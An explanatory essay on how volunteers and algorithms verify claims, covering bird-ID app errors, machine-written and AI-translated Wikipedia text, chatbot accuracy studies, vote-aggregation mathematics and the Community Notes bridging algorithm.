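Tim Carney reviews records from several counties in Maryland. In a typical migration season he might have had to email observers about up to 50 reports, but his workload grew dramatically as more people relied on the Merlin app, according to Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*. Neither Carney nor eBird gives a total for the extra work, so the evidence is the experience of a few reviewers. The workload grew because an observer can copy a name from the app in seconds, while the reviewer has to write an email, wait for a reply and perhaps listen to a recording.

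Some of Merlin's mistakes are easy to catch. It led users to report a little ringed plover, a European bird, in Arkansas, and a plush-crested jay, a South American bird, in a Michigan garden. Birdwatchers noticed quickly, partly because eBird emails reports of rare birds to people nearby, and some posted the errors on social media.

Mistakes about native birds cause more concern. The Philadelphia vireo is an uncommon migrant in much of North America and sounds very like the common red-eyed vireo. Even experienced birdwatchers have trouble telling them apart by ear, because the difference lies in the rhythm of the whole song. Merlin analyses sound three seconds at a time, so it can miss that rhythm. For the same reason, it mistakes mockingbirds for the birds they imitate. Reports of Philadelphia vireos have risen sharply, and each one is plausible.

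Reviewers cannot simply reject these reports, because some of the increase may be real. If they treated every surprising identification as an error, they would preserve the mistakes of earlier observers. Drew Weber, who manages Merlin, thinks people probably used to overlook Philadelphia vireos. Merlin also picks up high-pitched species, such as the blackpoll warbler, that birdwatchers with hearing loss often miss. When Audubon asked, the eBird team did not yet know whether Merlin was adding bias to the database or removing it.

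A recording resolves many of these cases. eBird asks people who rely on Merlin to upload the sound file, and Carney would like them to note when the bird sings in it. The reviewer can then judge the song instead of the observer's reliability. The file can also help train Merlin. eBird still advises people to look for the bird before reporting it, particularly when it is easy to confuse with another.

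### Machine-written text on Wikipedia

Chatbot text on Wikipedia is often unlabelled, so editors first have to recognise it. Some noticed articles written in an unnatural style and found they could get ChatGPT to write similarly. They collected its stock phrases and formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to share what they had learned. Ilyas Lebleu, a founding member, says in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the phrases let editors find the most blatant examples quickly.

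Style is only a clue that something may be wrong. To find a factual error, a Wikipedia editor usually has to compare a sentence with the source it cites. The site's rules help because they require the cited source to support the claim.

Lebleu used this method in 2026 on articles from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models. A draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Lebleu looked up the page and found no mention of the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only suspicious ones. Some had swapped sources or added sentences with no source, and one, on the 1879 French Senate election, had paragraphs that cited unrelated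 material.

Anyone who could read French and get hold of the book could have seen that the page did not mention this family, without being an authority on French families. An identifier on iNaturalist, by contrast, has to know the species. Many more people can therefore check sources, but doing so tests only whether the source supports the sentence. If the book itself had been wrong, Lebleu's check would not have caught the error.

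The translations came in faster than volunteers could check them one by one. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected five to 20 articles a week. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that it had no fixed quota, paid by the hour and required translators to check their sources. He said some of the problem articles came from people who had worked unusually fast.

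Wikipedia's editors responded with a rule that translators who receive four justified warnings within six months, for text that its sources do not support, will be blocked after the next offence. Editors may then delete a blocked translator's work without checking every sentence, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. This saves a great deal of labour but loses some accurate text. The association also began asking translators to run each draft through a second language model to look for differences from the original article. Zimmermann described this as an addition to human checking and accepted that it could fail.

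*Generative AI and Wikipedia* (Wiki Education, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia adopted a guideline in March 2026 against adding text from chatbots, although it still allows AI-assisted translation and light copyediting. An editor who recognises chatbot text can now object to it without first finding a false statement. This approach doesn't work for a chatbot's own answers, since all of them are machine-written.

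Wiki Education, which helps students and other newcomers write for Wikipedia, has measured how much work a full check takes. It ran all 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 178 of them (about 6%). In the summer of 2025, about half of the organisation's staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

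Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant works that did not contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault, and many of them looked acceptable on a quick reading.

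A sentence may be true even if its source does not support it. The staff had no practical way to tell which unsupported sentences were true, so they cut some articles down to a few lines, moved others back to drafts and proposed others for deletion. An enthusiast who knew the subject might have recognised which sentences were right and found proper sources for them.

The review covered only the flagged articles, so it does not show how often people make the same mistake without a chatbot. Wiki Education also has no good way of knowing how much AI text Pangram misses. Its paid staff spent a month on 178 articles, which volunteers might not have done, especially since, by the organisation's account, the cleanup took far longer than the writing.

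Wiki Education has since moved much of this work to the people who add the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the passage that supports each claim, according to its July 2026 update. If the contributor can do so, the text may return. The share of students' work that Pangram flags each term peaked in spring 2025 and has fallen to just above 10%. (The 6% in the earlier review was an average over several years, including some when few students used chatbots.) Wiki Education credits its training and automatic emails for the fall, though some students may have become better at disguising AI text.

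The organisation is also planning an exercise in which students take text that Pangram flagged in an earlier student's article, read the cited source and try to verify the claims. Beginners can do this because they have the source to check against.

### What a chatbot's answer lacks

In an early survey, *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) recruited ten experts from their own circles, in fields ranging from quantum information to opera and ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones, then graded ChatGPT's and YouChat's answers from one to five, with little to rely on except their own knowledge. This took each expert about an hour.

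Of the 200 answers, 111 got one of the two highest marks for accuracy and 38 got one of the two lowest. Both systems are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current ones, but the experts' difficulties are still relevant. The experts could spot mistakes an outsider would have missed. For example, the ballroom expert saw at once that YouChat had confused the Viennese waltz with the waltz and described the wrong dance. Good and bad answers were about equally fluent, so the writing did little to help a non-expert tell them apart.

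But the experts did not share a standard. When the opera expert asked whether Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT answered "No", then said that she was born in New York, and the expert gave it the lowest mark. YouChat answered "Yes" but got only two out of five. The linguist marked one answer as wrong while admitting that some linguists would agree with it. With one expert per subject, Peskoff and Stewart could not tell a chatbot's error from a disagreement within the field.

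The answers cited almost no sources, and the experts gave 170 of the 200 the lowest possible mark for sourcing. The neuroscientist rated one answer as completely accurate even though it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. The specialists who examined the "BVI noise" system also overlooked problems with citations.

Birdwatchers and iNaturalist identifiers have a photograph or recording that is independent of the software, so a specialist can form an opinion from it and then compare that with the name the software gave. A chatbot's statement about a camera comes with no such evidence. A collector has to check it against memory, a book or a camera on the shelf, and then persuade someone who has none of these.

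Chatbots that search the web now often cite pages, which makes their answers more like a Wikipedia article. A careful user can check whether the cited page mentions the mount, as Lebleu did with the book. This would expose an answer that misreports its source, but not one based on the pages of sellers who listed the camera wrongly, because those pages do say "screw mount".

A chatbot also cannot vouch for a claim as a contributor can. Carney can write to the person who reported a vireo and ask what they saw, and Wiki Education can ask a student to quote the supporting passage. If a user asks a chatbot how it knows about the mount, it may produce another plausible statement that the user also has to check.

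Chatbots have more than a billion users, and iNaturalist gets three-quarters of its identifications from about 2,000 people, so a useful number of camera collectors must already be talking to chatbots. But those collectors have no way to search for all the recent chatbot answers about 1950s cameras. iNaturalist sorts its records by species and place, so a limpet specialist can search for all the unidentified limpets. In late 2025 its leading limpet identifier found a photograph from Myanmar within days and recognised a species that nobody had posted to the site before.

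The camera's owner would first have to doubt the chatbot's answer, but could then post it on a collectors' forum with a photograph of the mount. The photograph would give members the same kind of evidence that an identifier has on iNaturalist, and most of them could probably settle the question in a minute.

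## How many judgements become one verdict, and how accurate it is

Suppose the camera's owner has no photograph to post, and five members of the collectors' forum reply from memory. Four say the camera has a screw mount, and one says it has a bayonet mount. The owner has to turn the five replies into one verdict, and will probably just count them. Mathematicians have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century and have found better methods than counting, but those methods rely on assumptions that may not hold in a small hobby.

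### Counting votes

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the basic result, his *jury theorem*, in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers when every judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and the judges are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the judges to tosses of a coin that favours the truth.

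If five judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 68% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right, which are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%. With 25 such judges, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority verdict that is right 32% of the time with five judges and 15% with 25. People can be this bad at one question even if they are good at the subject overall. Someone who knows 1950s cameras in general, but not this one, will say "screw mount". Asking more people like this would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

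The theorem also needs judges of similar skill. A collector who is right 95% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time. That vote is right only 82% of the time, because the other two can outvote the collector.

### Weighting judges by skill

A better rule gives skilled judges more weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a theorem that Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982. If the judges are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule gives each judge the weight

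w = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's chance of being right. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the judge's odds of being right, so the weight is the logarithm of those odds. The verdict goes to the answer with the larger total.

A judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and the collector, who is right 95% of the time, gets 2.94. Seven people at 60% who all disagree with the collector have a combined weight of 2.84, so the verdict follows the collector, but an eighth would reverse it. With seven against one, the collector would be right only about 53% of the time. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight. One who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for the screw mount counts as evidence for the bayonet.

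When one answer is more likely beforehand, the rule adds the logarithm of its odds to that side. This matters a good deal for AI errors. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of the time on such questions, and a collector who is also right 90% of the time says it is wrong. If their errors are independent, the two weights cancel, and the chance that the chatbot is wrong is 50%. A second independent collector of the same skill who agrees with the first raises it to 90%. As chatbots become more accurate, a single unsupported report should count less against them.

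In practice nobody knows these percentages, so the people running a scheme would have to estimate them from past answers. The formula would then give infinite weight to a member who has answered three questions out of three correctly. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule, in which the weight is the share of right answers minus one half. The collector then gets 0.45 and a judge at 60% gets 0.10, so the collector outweighs four such judges instead of seven. However, they point out that this rule cannot exploit a single very good expert the way the optimal rule can.

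They also give a Bayesian rule, which starts with an assumption about how skilled judges usually are. A simple version adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every newcomer's record. A newcomer who has got three out of three right is then treated as having got four out of five right, or 80%, which is enough to outweigh three people who are each right 60% of the time.

Even a longer record leaves some doubt about how accurate a person is. Someone who is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, and that person's judgement should outweigh only four people who are each right 60% of the time. On a subject as small as one maker's cameras, there may not be 20 questions with settled answers to test people on.

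### Estimating skill without an answer key

A record of right answers also requires someone to know which answers were right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this difficulty with medical records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway, from the pattern of agreement among the observers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips of people for signs such as boredom and confusion, sets it out in four steps:

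1. Estimate the most likely answer to each question from everyone's replies.
2. Treat those answers as correct and work out each person's error rate.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to the people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each answer the same 20 true-or-false questions about cameras. Ben and Cleo agree against Ana on two questions, Ana and Cleo agree against Ben on eight, Ana and Ben agree against Cleo on eight, and all three agree on the last two. Ana has sided with the majority 18 times, and Ben and Cleo 12 times each. Their log-odds weights are 2.20 for Ana and 0.41 for each of the others, so in the next round Ana's answer outweighs theirs on the two questions where they had outvoted her. Ana now matches the verdict on all 20 questions, while Ben and Cleo each match it on 10, which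 is no better than chance, so from then on the verdicts are Ana's answers.

If Ana is the expert, the method has identified her without anyone examining a camera. But with only three people and 20 questions, chance could have produced the same pattern. The full method uses probabilities instead of the fixed verdicts in this example. It also estimates each person's error rate separately for each true answer. On iNaturalist, this would reveal a user who called every insect a honey bee, because they would be right about all the honey bees and wrong about everything else.

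The method relies only on agreement between judges, so it can't check whether they are right. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels". The same paper notes that the method needs a fixed set of categories for all the questions. Collectors' replies often don't fit such categories. For example, "It takes the maker's own bayonet, except for some early ones" would first have to be turned into a true-or-false claim, and the exception would probably get lost.

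### When a minority knows better

The one forum member who said "bayonet" may have no track record. Asking members how confident they are might help, but people who make the usual guess are often confident too. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to answer the question and to predict how other people will answer it. The method then picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

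The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict a very high "yes" vote, the actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, and "no" wins.

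Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work in general by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital in the real world, where it is not, and 90% would say so if it were. People know roughly how the vote would go in each world but not which world they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than they predicted, so the answer is no.

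They also prove that no method can do this from votes and confidence alone. Their proof uses two simplified questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Votes and confidence are identical in the two cases, and only the predictions differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
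| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain was largest for state capitals, at 48%. It was 14% on 80 general-knowledge questions, because respondents mostly predicted a roughly even split, which gave the rule few chances to overturn a majority.

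Their test closest to the camera problem concerned the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Most art is cheap, so someone who does not recognise a work will sensibly guess a low price. Faced with a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the majority vote counted it once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to call a work expensive.

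A vote about the camera would go wrong in the same way, since everyone knows that the screw mount was common. A collector who knows about the bayonet would probably also predict that outsiders will say "screw mount". If members predicted that 85% would say "screw mount" and only 70% did, the bayonet would win under the rule. The rule therefore suits the errors that language models tend to make on obscure subjects, where a model's answer matches the reasonable guess of an uninformed person.

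The rule needs enough replies for percentages to be useful, and a question about this camera might attract only three. It can also be less accurate than a plain vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining language models' answers, gives an example in which the majority answer is right seven times in eight and the surprisingly popular answer is right three times in four. A dishonest member could also help a favoured answer by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring people on the accuracy of their predictions.

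### When judges share a source

Suppose four forum members say "screw mount" because they all read the same collectors' guide, and the guide is wrong. Their votes are not independent, even though they have not talked to each other. *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to assume that people who never influence each other vote independently, since something else, such as a misleading document, can lead them all to make the same errors.

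Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two judges assess the same false claim. The chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally reliable judges always make the same errors. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, independent judges will both accept 4% of them. This rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 20% with a correlation of 1, when the second judge adds nothing.

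Gorbett and colleagues found that a second opinion can add little, though they studied AI models rather than people. They had 15 models judge true and false claims in pairs. When both models in a pair accepted a claim in their written answers, it was false up to 37% of the time. Pairing models from different developers made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim, because that also depends on how accurate each model is. For a hobby, this suggests that recruiting collectors from different clubs is not enough, because each collector's accuracy also matters.

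If four collectors took their answer from the same guide, a majority vote counts that guide four times. Weighting by skill does the same and also overstates how certain the result is. When three collectors who are each right 80% of the time agree independently, they have a 98% chance of being right, but if all three took the answer from one guide that is right 80% of the time, the chance is still 80%.

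Dawid and Skene's method may do worse than a plain vote. The four readers of the guide agree on every camera in it, including the ones it gets wrong, so the method rates them as highly reliable. A collector who has handled the cameras disagrees with them exactly where the guide is wrong, and the method treats those correct answers as errors. Gorbett and colleagues note more generally that such methods usually assume independent errors and fail when judges share them.

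The surprisingly popular rule can still give the right answer when a guide is wrong, if the people who know better also know that most members trust the guide. It fails when the misinformed people are the ones who expect to be outvoted. Suppose the camera took a screw mount, but a few members had read an article wrongly saying it took a rare bayonet. They would think others had missed this and predict that few people would agree with them. The bayonet would then get more votes than predicted and win. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule selects the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this evidence can be misleading.

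Adding more hobbyists does not correct errors in the evidence they share. *Jury Theorems* describes a version of Condorcet's result that allows for shared evidence. In that version, a very large group is right only as often as its evidence points to the right answer. If a guide is correct for 90% of cameras, a million hobbyists who all rely on it will also be correct for 90%.

Asking the same judges about both a claim and its opposite, at different times, can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Anyone who agrees both that the camera takes only a screw mount and that it does not must be wrong once. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It would be a good way to catch volunteers who click "agree"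 without thinking, but it would miss the readers of the guide, because their wrong answers are consistent.

Asking members how they know is more useful, because four people who name the same guide can then count as one source. Members who talk before they vote are no longer independent, but discussion lets them share evidence. If one member posts a photograph of the bayonet, the others will all change their minds for the same good reason.

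### How accurate crowds have been

The best-known favourable result comes from a 2021 study of news headlines by Jennifer Allen and colleagues. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) reports that in this study, politically balanced groups of only twelve laypeople could judge headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers, even on contentious political stories. Later studies found similar results in other countries and on other platforms.

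Studies of real notes have had more mixed results. In 2022, Saeed and colleagues compared volunteers' notes with experts' fact-checks. According to Wack and colleagues, the volunteers matched the experts in some settings, but they relied on inconsistent sources, and in other settings their work produced no result that anyone could act on. Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that early contributors to the programme now called Community Notes mostly chose to check their political opponents, although the notes they wrote were accurate.

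Volunteers can skip whatever looks like hard work, whereas an experiment can pay every participant to judge every headline. Wack and colleagues examined what happens when volunteers can choose, using 2,250 posts about vaccines on X from January 2024 to June 2025, all of which had a proposed note. They asked 382 people in the United States to rate how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check, with two people assigned to each post.

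Posts that people rated easiest to check received a public note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those rated hardest. Contributors proposed as many notes for the hardest posts, but fewer people rated those notes. The best note on a post in the hardest group received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on a post in the easiest group. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not differ significantly, so raters seem to have skipped the notes on hard posts rather than disagreed with them.

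The result has other possible explanations. Notes on hard posts cited slightly fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support. The two people who rated a post also often disagreed about its difficulty, though such noise would tend to hide a real effect. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check whether the harder claims were more often true, which would have justified leaving them alone, and found no significant difference. The result probably does reflect effort, and it is unwelcome here because the harder claims were also more believable, as a wrong lens mount would be.

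Even a huge programme can depend on a few people. About 1.3 million people have rated at least one note on Community Notes, but Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings. When they reran the programme's published scoring code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for display (about 3%) no longer did. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how many judgements a given verdict rests on, though the result does not show that those notes were wrong.

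### Checking an answer that is usually right

Participants in the headline studies judged claims that other people had made. Someone who checks a chatbot has just read a fluent answer from a system that is usually right, and may be inclined to believe it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people resist that inclination. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban.

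For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI help, they gave final estimates. They had read in the instructions that the model was usually right but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the model to help them check its answer.

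Participants with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups spent 20 minutes on each question and did about as well as if they had accepted all of the model's output.

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Their written explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took that as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The list of questions did not help much, since experts thought only about 39% of the suggestions for problems the model got wrong would lead a beginner towards the right answer.

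This is especially worrying for claims about niche subjects. When hardly anyone has written about a subject, finding nothing that contradicts a claim is weak evidence for it. A volunteer who finds only sellers' mistaken listings will become more confident that the wrong mount is correct.

The participants were not experts in law, surgery or Lojban, however, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker in people who are. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment also suggests this. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, people who gave the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who gave a wrong one, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants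 answered when they knew and deferred to the model when they did not.

They regard this as a poor strategy for overseeing AI, because it stops working once the model's knowledge covers everything its human judges know. It's close to ideal for enthusiasts, since the purpose of asking them is to get facts the model lacks. The second half of the strategy is the problem. If someone who doesn't know the camera clicks "agree" because chatbots are usually right, the model's answer is in effect counted twice, and the model becomes a source that the judges share.

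A scheme could reduce this problem by offering an "I don't know" button and by asking "Which mount does this camera take?" before showing the chatbot's answer. Showing people the case for both answers may also help. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone got 75% of the questions right, people who chatted with it got 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both sides got 73%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the study, reports that this last group did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

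### From headlines to lens mounts

The good results with headlines depend on conditions that niche facts often lack. Laypeople can usually look up a headline they doubt, and even if they don't, they have some general sense of what is plausible. This gives each judge a better than even chance of being right, as Condorcet's theorem requires. With a camera that is an exception to the usual pattern, a search finds little and the plausible answer is wrong, so twelve laypeople would probably agree on the screw mount.

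Researchers can also measure a crowd's accuracy on headlines by comparing its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Nobody professionally fact-checks claims about obscure cameras, so a scheme's organisers would find it hard to tell how often its verdicts were right. iNaturalist's estimates of 91% to 95% are probably a better guide than the headline studies because its volunteers answer specialised questions, though they have photographs to help them.

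Niche facts, however, may need far fewer judges. If five collectors are each right 90% of the time and learnt about the camera independently, their majority would be right 99% of the time. It would take a majority vote of about 65 independent people, each right 60% of the time, to match one collector who is right 95% of the time. A hobby with a few dozen serious members could settle many such questions, provided that the right five reply and the owner can tell them apart from people who are guessing. A collector who replies "I own two of these, and both have the bayonet" should count for more than any number of voters who cannot say how they know.

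## Partisanship, and requiring agreement across opposing sides

The methods described so far assume that the people judging a claim are trying to get it right. On political subjects, some of them are also trying to help their own side. The designers of Community Notes built its scoring rule around this problem and published it in full. The rule may suit a similar scheme for hobbyists less well, even though it would be easy to copy, because hobbyists seldom divide along party lines, and when they disagree, one group may know more than the other.

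### Whom volunteers choose to check

The early contributors whom Allen, Martel and Rand studied mostly checked their political opponents. They were also more likely to rate a note as unhelpful if its writer came from the other side, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. Checking opponents does little harm if both sides do it, because each side then covers posts that the other would leave alone. Marking down opponents' notes is more damaging because it can keep an accurate correction from appearing.

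Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in 2025 that Community Notes contributors on X flagged posts by Republicans as misleading more often than posts by Democrats. Contributors may look harder for Republicans' mistakes, or Republicans may post more misleading claims. According to Nudo and colleagues, the study shows that neither biased raters nor the make-up of X's users can explain the gap alone.

Other comparisons do not settle the matter, which Chuai and colleagues consider open. PolitiFact's journalists rate Republican statements false about three times as often as Democratic ones, but they also choose which statements to check. When X let ordinary users request notes, they disproportionately requested them for Democrats' posts, while contributors kept writing more notes about Republicans' posts. Requiring raters from both sides to approve each note helps only in part, because they can reject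 unfair notes but cannot make up for notes that nobody wrote.

Nudo and colleagues tried to measure the raters' own leanings. They used notes on posts by about 39,000 accounts with a known party to score each rater from −1 (always favoured Democrats) to 1 (always favoured Republicans). The average was −0.08, close to neutral. The most active tenth of raters were much more polarised and leaned more towards Republicans. But if one party's posts contain more errors, a fair rater will approve more notes against that party and will look biased on this score.

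### How the bridging algorithm works

At first, a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings said "helpful". A note could pass with one party's support if few people from the other party rated it, and outside researchers warned that coordinated voters could abuse the rule. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the replacement they developed at Twitter, where the programme was then called Birdwatch. It is a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring rule that favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

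The algorithm counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i<sub>u</sub> is the leniency of this particular rater.
- i<sub>n</sub> is the note's general helpfulness.
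- f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis, with 0 as the neutral point.

Multiplying the rater's position by the note's gives a positive number if they are on the same side of the axis, which raises the prediction, and a negative number if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. In the formula, a shared viewpoint can therefore account for a left-wing rater's approval of a left-wing note, but only that rater's leniency or the note's general helpfulness can account for a right-wing rater's approval of the same note.

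The algorithm works out people's positions from their ratings, without data on who is left-wing. It starts from arbitrary positions and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, which places people who rate the same notes alike near each other. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a comparison across 13 countries in which the resulting axis matched independent measures of left and right. Meta also defines sides by past behaviour. Its *Community Notes* page says the company looks for agreement among contributors "who have a history of rating differently".

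The algorithm also penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for positions. So when shared viewpoint and general helpfulness would explain the ratings equally well, it attributes most of the approval to shared viewpoint.

Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its general helpfulness is above 0.4 and its position is within 0.5 of neutral. These values come from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes the code X had published by June 2025. The full system runs several versions of the model and adds further checks.

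Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten find each note helpful. The left-wing raters all have a position of −1 and the right-wing raters a position of 1. Nobody is unusually lenient, and μ is 0.2. With these numbers fixed, the formula and its penalties give the following results:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
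| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all ratings | 80% | 80% |
| General helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Position | −0.50 | 0 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note B's average rating is 0.8 on both sides. Subtracting μ leaves a general helpfulness of 0.6, which the penalty lowers slightly. Note A averages 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting μ leaves 0.3. Note A's eight left-wing raters have no more influence as a group than its two right-wing raters, because the formula attributes the difference between the sides to the note's position.

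If ten left-wing people all found Note A helpful and nobody on the right rated it, its general helpfulness would be only 0.13. Ratings from one side cannot show whether a note is helpful or merely agreeable to that side, so the unequal penalties determine how the approval is split, with five-sixths attributed to the note's position.

After a first round of scoring, the algorithm drops raters whose ratings matched its provisional results less than about two-thirds of the time, then scores the notes again. In the 2022 version, this filter and another that dropped people who had written poor notes together removed roughly half of the raters.

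Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than those who saw none. For notes that passed the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to pick the algorithm, so 41% may overstate its effect. With new notes in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though those notes only had to meet a lower bar than the one for public display. Democrats also found the new algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten. These results show that the notes persuaded people and seemed useful to them, but a persuasive note that was wrong could also have done well.

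### What the rule costs

Requiring agreement across opposing sides keeps one-sided notes off X, but it also blocks some helpful ones. Truong and colleagues measured this with simulated ratings so that they could decide which notes were truly helpful. They gave the simulated raters and notes a pattern of activity like the real one, then ran X's code on the ratings. With honest raters, the algorithm typically missed more than 40% of the helpful notes, and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it showed were unhelpful.

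A shortage of ratings seems to cause much of this. Notes in the main simulations had about 92 ratings on average. In a smaller test, 2,000 simulated people each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The comparison is rough because the tests differed in other ways, but it suggests the algorithm would work poorly for a hobby in which a claim might attract five ratings.

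Truong and colleagues also simulated groups of raters who tried to keep particular notes off the site. A group of 5% to 20% of all raters, which would be at most six people among 30 collectors, could suppress almost all the helpful notes it targeted, with little effect on other notes. The group could be smaller when the other raters were polarised.

The simulations don't show how often people try this, but some do. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note about Jacqueline Kennedy as unhelpful. The note had qualified for display about three hours after its writer proposed it and lost that status after about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel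 and another.

The appeal may not have caused the change, because displayed notes often disappear. Chuai and colleagues examined 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about science or the economy were more likely than others to keep it, and notes about health or politics were less likely.

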